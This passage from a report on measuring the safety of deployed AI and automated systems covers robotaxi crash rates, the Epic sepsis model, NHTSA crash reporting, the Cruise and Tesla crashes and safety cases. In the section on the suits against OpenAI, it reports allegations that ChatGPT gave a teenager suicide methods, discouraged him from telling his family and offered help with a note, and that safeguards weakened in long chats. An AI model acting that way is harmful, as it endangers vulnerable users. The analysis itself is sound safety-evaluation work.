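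The IIHS sample is also too small to give precise crash rates for Austin or for cyclists. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes. For cyclists, the data are compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. Waymo's longer record is more informative about cyclists, with 9 crashes that injured them compared with 65.

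Insurance claims provide a measure of harm that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when the comparison was limited to recent car models with modern driver assistance, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did the study together, so it isn't fully independent.

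Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The rates therefore apply to those conditions. Critics also object that the benchmark is the average driver rather than the careful and competent driver of the British standard. No one knows how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate isn't available. If they had a third fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower than theirs.

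Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo (2026) went further than its data when it told the public that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. In its data, 841 is the best estimate of the reduction in injury crashes, not a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 510.

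Other robotaxi companies don't publish comparable mileage, and no national rule requires them to. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes by cars from Cruise, which has since stopped its driverless service, but couldn't calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The mix can show that a relatively small share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether the company has few crashes overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the present data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

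### Deaths

Waymo says its vehicles have not yet driven enough miles to give a statistically significant result for deaths alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

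Over 271 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes for human drivers rises to about six. Waymo could claim a lower rate if it had no fatal crashes, by the zero-event formula, and could still do so narrowly with one. With two, the 95% upper bound is 0.023 per million miles, just above the human rate. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes since the IIHS study period ended, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Such a crash counts toward the rate even though the robotaxi did nothing to cause it.

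There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars will prove less deadly than human drivers. They keep to the speed limit and have no driver who could be drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself. They covered only crashes that human drivers had caused, so they can't reveal kinds of fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

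### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including five after the company said it had updated its software.

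Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to change their software, without taking them off the road. The district reported more illegal passes after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

No child was hit during the illegal passes in Austin, so they don't affect the crash rates. Like the warehouse robots' near misses, they still count under NIST's definition of safety. Even a few injuries would barely change the average rate. If a fleet illegally passes 200 stopped buses a year and one pass in 500 injures a child, it injures one child every two and a half years on average. If the fleet has 100 injury crashes a year, these crashes make up 0.4% of the total.

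The number of stopped school buses that self-driving cars meet is also a better measure of exposure to this hazard than miles driven. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 20, the failure rate would be 1%, regardless of how many miles they drove. According to surveys of bus drivers, human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, tens of millions of times a school year. Without a count of the stopped buses each group meets, nobody can compare their rates.

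A fine changes one driver's behavior, but every car in the fleet runs much the same software and is likely to repeat the mistake until an update fixes it. A residual-risk record should therefore list stopped buses as a separate hazard with its own count and limit, whatever the overall crash rate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Waymo's record is unusually detailed, and it is good on the measures it covers. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals had access to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers published a large test of it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provided the model.

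Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

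At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis, so roughly one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received prompt antibiotics. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert level can reduce missed cases but add false alarms, or the reverse, but it doesn't change the area under the curve.

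The size of the gap depends partly on when the scores are taken. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, retested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, it did about as well as chance. The model seems to have picked up signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as an order for a blood test. A developer can truthfully report a high figure for a model like this even if it gives doctors little information they don't already have.

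Performance can also change after a hospital has checked it. Another study followed the model's alerts in 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of those patients were sicker, so not every extra alert was false, but staff had many more to handle. Michigan turned off its alerts that April.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The older results don't apply to it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about another, so each hospital has to measure its own results.

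These studies measured how often the model was wrong, not how many deaths or injuries it caused. A case the model misses harms the patient only if staff also miss it or act later because no alert came.

### OpenAI's estimates of conversations about suicide

For chatbots, even a count of harms is usually unavailable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) instead estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

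These figures measure exposure, meaning how many people in danger were talking to ChatGPT. Many of them would have been suicidal without it. The 0.15% includes both people who may have gotten worse because of a conversation, as several lawsuits allege, and people who may have called a helpline because the chatbot suggested it.

The share can also change while the number of people at risk stays the same. If another 400 million people began using ChatGPT only for spreadsheets, the 0.15% would fall to 0.10%. The weekly figures cannot be added up to get a yearly total, because the 1.2 million people counted each week could be mostly the same people or mostly new ones.

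Rare cases are also hard to detect without many false alarms, as with the dosing assistant's alarm for unfamiliar inputs. If 0.15% of 800 million users are at risk, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users flags about 1.08 million people who are at risk and about 800,000 who are not. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

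OpenAI also reported that, on a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is closer to a measure of safety, but it isn't a rate of harm either. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being hard. The clinicians who judged responses for the company also disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases.

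To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what happened to people after using the chatbot and what would have happened otherwise. They could randomly assign at-risk users to one of two versions of its safeguards and, with consent, compare later self-harm. Such a study would need very many participants and careful ethical review, and OpenAI would have to let outsiders link its data to medical records.

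### Obstacles to monitoring after deployment

In 2025, NIST's AI center asked about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies, what makes deployed AI hard to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) combines their answers with a review of 87 papers.

Many of the obstacles concern counting harms. There are no trusted standards for what to monitor or how, and each incident database has its own criteria. One workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Newspapers are much less likely to report a chatbot's bad advice to one person at home than a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine. If both happen equally often, a database built from news stories will make the chatbot look safer.

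Exposure is no easier to measure. Developers may not know how people use their model once another company has built it into a product, and deployers may not know what the model was trained on. Employers may not know how much their staff use chatbots at work through personal accounts. In the earlier dosing assistant example, the developer might know how many requests arrive but not how many patients received the recommended dose, while the hospital knows the doses but not which model version produced each recommendation. Neither can calculate a model version's rate of harm without the other's records.

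Activity logs from deployed systems may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Removing names isn't always enough to protect privacy, since the times and details of what someone did can identify them. Companies can publish totals instead, but these may not show that the harm occurs in only one hospital ward or age group.

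Systems are updated so often that a monitoring team may still be collecting evidence on one version when the next is released. People can't review every output of a large system, so companies use other AI models to judge outputs, and those models' mistakes affect the measured rate of harm. The same request can also produce different answers. One participant said that measuring and recording uncertainty is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

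Cost and competition make rates of harm harder to measure. Monitoring takes computing power and trained staff, and a company that looks harder for failures will usually report more of them than a competitor that doesn't. Rao and colleagues document these obstacles but don't set requirements to overcome them. The IIHS researchers want robotaxi companies to publish their exposure along with their incidents. A rule requiring this of every developer would remove part of the disadvantage, because companies couldn't hide their rates by withholding the number of miles or conversations.

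## Incident reports and accident investigations

NIST lists documenting risks "based on empirical evidence of incidents" as one of four practices for safe operation. An organization can do this even when it has no reliable measure of exposure. The evidence comes from incident reports, which companies file in large numbers and usually in little detail, and from investigations, which can take years to explain a single event.

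### Who must report, and what the public sees

Most reporting schemes cover one industry or one kind of harm.

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Vehicle makers, developers and operators named in the order | A crash with automation in use in the last 30 seconds and certain injuries or damage | 5 days for serious crashes, the middle of the next month for others | Monthly data files, with some details withheld |
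| The adverse-event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), long known as MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; doctors and patients may | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or (for manufacturers and importers) a malfunction that could cause one | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | Searchable reports without patients' names |
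| AI Incident Database | Nobody must; anyone may | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | None | Everything the editors accept, mostly from news stories |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | The Act requires no public register |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power | A "critical safety incident", such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |

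The EU duty in the table will have little effect before December 2027 because of the postponement. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California keeps individual incident reports confidential because they may describe security weaknesses or trade secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but a hospital that uses a model involved in an incident probably won't learn much from a yearly summary with the names removed.

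### NHTSA's crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order is the most developed of these schemes for AI. The agency's page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain, from "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Both are subject to the 30-second rule, which covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company therefore still has to report a crash if the driver takes the wheel eight seconds before hitting a cyclist.

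NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires a crash report within five days if anyone dies or goes to the hospital, if any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, the same applies if a vehicle has to be towed. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, so if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two other cars collide behind it, its operator must report that too.

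The order doesn't require companies to report events without a collision. This excludes the incidents in Austin where Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, because nobody was hit, and it excludes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of such interference by July 2026. The agency can find such patterns through complaints and news reports, and the order leaves it free to investigate incidents that aren't crashes, but it can't count on companies to report them.

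The 2025 amendment also gave companies more time to report the most serious crashes, which they previously had to report within one day. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA's justification for continuing the scheme, explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The change seems reasonable, since faster reports are of little use if the agency doesn't act on them sooner.

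Another change makes the figures harder to compare over time. Companies used to report every crash of an automated driving system, but they may now leave out a minor crash if the damage is under $1,000 and another vehicle ran into theirs. A robotaxi company's count could therefore have fallen in the summer of 2025 even if its cars were no safer.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to keep confidential the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. Readers need all three to check a claim of safety under defined conditions. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details. They ask why the agency allows this, since its chief counsel can reject confidentiality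 claims.

### Late, missing and vague reports

NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's reporting in August 2025 because the company had submitted reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). In October, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 potentially delayed reports and asked Tesla when it had first learned of each crash. The deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so a report filed months after the crash can still be on time.

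NHTSA also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, even though a newspaper had covered it. Under the order, a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company disputes it. The agency's questions are not findings of a violation, and Tesla may have had a good explanation for not reporting some of the crashes.

Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each late report counts as a violation, a company with 100 late reports would reach the maximum in about 50 days. The penalties are large enough to matter to most companies if the agency finds the missing reports.

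Crashes of privately owned cars are especially easy to miss. Some cars send data to the manufacturer after a crash, but others can't, and a crash may destroy the equipment that sends it. The manufacturer then depends on the owner to call and mention that driver assistance was on.

Some medical device problems are reported late or not at all. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. The rules have become much stricter since, but *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) found that about 14% of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 arrived late, most of them after more than six months. Another 71% arrived within 30 days, and the rest had missing or invalid dates.

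A report may contain too little detail to be useful, even if it is filed on time. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the incident in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, didn't contain enough information to decide.

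Self-driving car companies have far more data than most device makers and don't necessarily share it. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) examined the reports that companies file with California and Massachusetts. California relies mainly on a written description of the incident and sets no standard for its quality. The cars record vast amounts of detailed sensor data, but neither state requires companies to submit it. The paper concludes that companies won't volunteer data that nobody specifically requires, which fits the experience with NHTSA's order.

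### What a count depends on

The number of reports that an agency receives is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

A count alone can't show which of the three has changed, and NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit their mileage. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) pointed out that researchers therefore had to rely on whatever rates the manufacturers chose to publish. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes NHTSA's order as useful for surveillance but not for comparing risks.

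Differences in the share of crashes that companies learn about can mislead as badly as missing mileage, though they get less attention. Suppose two carmakers' fleets each travel 100 million miles with driver assistance and have 50 serious crashes. The first company's cars report almost every crash automatically, so it learns of 45. The second relies on phone calls and learns of ten. The first company's cars appear four and a half times as dangerous, and dividing by miles doesn't help because both fleets drove the same distance.

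The senators want NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, fleet size and incidents without a crash. They object to how Tesla supports its claims that its Full Self-Driving feature, a Level 2 system, is much safer than a human driver. According to their letter, which relies largely on a Reuters investigation, Tesla counts a crash only if the feature was active within five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The senators also write that Tesla compares its own airbag-deployment crashes with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Tesla does acknowledge in its safety report that lost connectivity and damaged equipment can affect which events it captures.

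According to the senators, NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a scorecard. That is a fair defense of the order's design, but it leaves the public with the companies' own scorecards. Adding mileage to the reports seems to require little extra work. NHTSA estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, about the work of ten full-time employees, and robotaxi operators already know how far their cars have driven. For driver assistance, mileage should come with an estimate of how many crashes the manufacturer never hears about.

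### Turning reports into tests

An engineer can look for hazards without knowing how often incidents occur. One reliable report is enough to prove that something can happen, and several similar reports suggest where to look first.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai that owners add to their own cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11. A crash rate cannot be calculated without a mileage figure, and opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

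Still, the five crashes have an obvious feature in common that engineers can test. On a closed track, they could place a dummy car in the lane and approach it at highway speed, by day and by night, with its lights on and off, and with half of it on the shoulder. They would record how far from the dummy the system first brakes and when it warns the driver. If the system failed to brake in 30 of 100 runs, they would know the hazard is real and under which conditions it is worst.

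Incident reports can also show that the problem lies outside the software. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reviews AI incidents and sorts them into six groups. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which comes from how an organization fits a system into its work. CSET warns that safeguards aimed only at the model could neglect the last two. A report on a wrong drug dose should therefore include both the software version and the number of patients the doctor had that night.

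Makers also need to test for hazards that nobody has reported. If they tested only for what has already gone wrong, they would miss new failures and underrepresent those that leave no survivors or no data.

### What NIST's incident workshop found

Someone also has to respond to an incident and preserve the evidence. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published their views that November in Internal Report 8621. The report sets no requirements. It identifies areas for further work, including monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

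Evidence about an AI incident is easy to lose. If a dosing assistant recommends a fatal dose, the hospital's first priority is to protect other patients, and its staff may restart the system and erase the logs that would explain the error. The developer may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. A plan made in advance can specify which logs to copy before a restart and whom to call.

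NIST's opening workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate work on each. The line between the two isn't obvious. Sean McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, argued at the workshop that it is a security incident when a company's model answers a request it isn't supposed to answer. The NIST slides, however, list using a model to help create a biological weapon as an example of misuse.

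Whether an incident is classed as a security problem or an accident can affect who learns about it. McGregor described AI security as technically hard but "commercially simpler", because companies already collaborate on weaknesses that attackers exploit. They have less reason to be open about accidents, since admitting that a product injured someone may be used against them in a lawsuit.

The NIST presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished formal reports to a government body from a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Both are necessary because a regulator that receives a confidential report can demand a repair, but the report won't help another developer whose system has the same flaw unless somebody shares the lesson.

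### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data. Their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, explain why the car dragged the woman. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull out of traffic. It had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of its cameras, so it detected no reason to stay where it was. The car reached about 7 miles per hour before it registered a fault in the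 movement of its wheels and came to its final stop.

Cruise's designers had assumed that a car is safer at the side of the road than in a traffic lane. This is true after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check. In its November 2023 recall notice, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise acknowledged that the software could pull over when it should have remained stationary.

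A single case can show little beyond how one failure happened and where to correct it. Investigators could use the sensor records to trace how the wrong classification led to the injury, and Cruise could change the software at a specific point. Other companies could re-create the scene with a dummy.

The crash gives only a rough idea of how often such an event would happen. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. One event in that distance gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because people calculate a rate for this kind of event only after one has happened. Cruise's recall notice estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles.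 That estimate falls within the interval, but the interval is so wide that the crash is very weak evidence for it.

Cruise also failed to give regulators a full account of the crash. Its staff met several agencies the next day and intended to show them a video of the whole event. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, although senior managers knew of it. The company was preoccupied with correcting press reports that its car had caused the first collision. Its written reports to NHTSA, due after one day and ten days, also left out the dragging, and haste might explain the omission from the first report but not from the second.

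California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to mislead them. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, however, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. This contrast is a reason to be cautious about what a company's own inquiry concludes about its motives, even if the inquiry's engineering analysis is sound.

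A database of crash types would have accurately listed this event as a pedestrian collision that a human driver had started, but it would have left out the most important part, the dragging. That detail belonged in the narrative, one of the three fields that companies may now ask NHTSA to withhold.

### A fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

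Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on limited-access highways and to pay full attention. McGee met neither condition, but the car did not enforce the first, so he could use Autopilot on a road that ended at an intersection.

After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is appropriate. This argument has some logic, since the driver is supposed to be in charge at every moment, but it is much weaker once the company knows that drivers use the system outside those conditions and look away, which is foreseeable misuse.

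The Benavides family and Angulo sued. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that Tesla had failed to warn of its limits. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding and had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, so Tesla argued that no car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash.

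On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In a separate case, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot, as the senators' letter notes.

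The jury's 33% is a share of legal responsibility for one crash. It does not mean that Autopilot causes a third of the crashes that happen while it is on, or that there was a one-in-three chance it caused this one. The two sides' accounts of the physical events are largely compatible. McGee pressed the accelerator, and the car allowed Autopilot on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether a better design would have kept him from relying on Autopilot, which no recording of the crash can settle.

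The verdict therefore doesn't refute Tesla's claims about its average crash rate, though the senators give other reasons to doubt them. The jury had to decide whether the system was defective, and a low average crash rate wouldn't settle that. A system could prevent many crashes on highways and still be defective because drivers can use it on roads with stop signs.

Tesla said that it did not have some of the crash data, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. A family without the money for such an expert might have gone to trial with only the driver's memory and the marks on the road. If the crash happened today, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA within five days of learning about it, but the public might see a report with the narrative removed.

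### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. They later amended the complaint to allege that the company had weakened its safeguards before his death.

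In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the user's death. It argued that the full record shows ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he got around its safeguards. It also pointed to its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid bypassing protective measures.

Those terms are the defined conditions in this case, and they resemble the Tesla manual. A rule that minors need parental consent protects few of them if the product doesn't check ages or ask a parent. OpenAI's answer describes the conduct as misuse, while Raunak and Cihon's slides list a chatbot that encourages self-harm as an example of malfunction. A company that sees misuse may write a stricter rule for users, but one that sees a malfunction has to repair the model.

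Another assumption was that safeguards would keep working throughout a conversation. On the day Adam's family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. This statement supports the family's account of one possible path to harm but doesn't prove that it happened to Adam. Testers can check for such degradation by running conversations of 10, 100 and 1,000 messages with the same warning signs and comparing the replies.

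Causation is much harder to establish than in the Cruise case. The car's data record both the software's decisions and the movement that injured the woman. Chat logs record every word the model produced, but not how those words affected the reader or what would have happened without them. Experts can testify about this and a jury can reach a verdict, but the verdict would rest more on judgment than on measurement.

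None of the American schemes in the table would have required a report of this death. ChatGPT isn't a car or an approved medical device, and SB 53, which wasn't yet in force, covers a narrower group of disasters. Lawsuits and news coverage brought the case to public attention, so similar deaths in families that didn't sue or speak to a reporter may be unknown.

State governments have since brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and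 wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. These suits may produce better evidence of how often such harms occur than a single family's case, because states can demand internal records that cover many users.

Without such records, even a long list of cases gives no rate. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users of late 2025 died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, that would be

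800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year

whether or not the chatbot had any effect. Many of them would have used it in their last weeks, as they would have used a phone or a search engine. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the total by 1%, the difference would be 720 deaths a year, far more than the number of lawsuits and yet too small to notice in national statistics.

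## Safety cases, system cards and other documents that combine the evidence

Before releasing an AI system, a company may have a hazard analysis, a long test without injuries, a simulation and incident reports, and these can support different conclusions about the system's safety. Somebody has to weigh them and write down the result. In the most dangerous industries, engineers do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. AI developers more often publish looser documents, such as system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards.

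### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, a true-or-false statement such as "this robot is acceptably safe". The *context* specifies the conditions in which the claim should hold and defines its terms, including how much harm counts as acceptable. The *evidence* can be anything that bears on the claim, from test results to expert reviews. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning as a bridge between the two.

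The argument linking the evidence to the safety claim is the easiest part to leave out. A company can infer little about next year's safety from a test of 300,000 km without an injury unless next year's streets, pedestrians and software resemble those in the test. Readers can check that assumption if the company writes it down.

*Defeaters* are reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The company can answer a defeater with more evidence, or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise the doubt remains, and someone has to estimate the resulting risk and decide whether to accept it.

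Companies usually split a large claim into smaller ones. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, starts with the claim that its vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It divides this into five claims: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, resilient, continuously improving and trustworthy. Below these are narrower claims, such as the claim that the company measures and analyzes certain safety indicators, which an audit could confirm. Narrow claims are easier to check, but if the company leaves one out, the top claim could be false even though all the listed ones are true. The company also has to show that the list is complete.

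### A delivery robot whose tests and incidents disagree

Suppose a company that delivers groceries by sidewalk robot tolerates one pedestrian injury per 50,000 km. Before the launch, the robots drive 300,000 km around an office park without injuring anyone, so the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is one per 100,000 km, half the tolerated rate. The robots then injure three people in their first 40,000 km of service in a town.

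If the true injury rate were as high as the test's upper bound, the chance of three or more injuries in 40,000 km would be less than 1%, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The incident reports show that all three injured people were blind and tripped over a robot waiting on a curb ramp. No blind people walked through the office park during the test. The company could hide the conflict with the test results by combining all the data, since three injuries in 340,000 km is one per 113,000 km, which appears to be well within the tolerance.

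Video from the robots shows that people with white canes came up to a waiting robot 100 times in those 40,000 km, touched it 12 times and were hurt three times. The company changes the software so that robots wait beside the ramp and beep. Blind volunteers then walk past a waiting robot 500 times, with a helper ready to catch them, and touch it twice. If one contact in four still leads to an injury, and a robot meets somebody with a cane once every 400 km, the new rate is

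2/500 × 1/4 × 1/400 = 1/400,000

or one injury per 400,000 km. With so few contacts the upper bound is higher, about one per 127,000 km. Added to the bound for everyone else, it comes to one per 56,000 km, just inside the tolerance.

That average is misleading for the people most at risk. A blind resident who passes a waiting robot once a week could expect an injury about every 20 years, and the volunteers' walks don't rule out one every six years. The safety case might then look like this:

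| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robots injure no more than one pedestrian per 50,000 km |
| Context | Sidewalks in one town, daylight, walking pace, current software. Robots wait beside curb ramps, never on them |
| Evidence | 300,000 km without an injury; three incident reports with video; 500 walks by blind volunteers |
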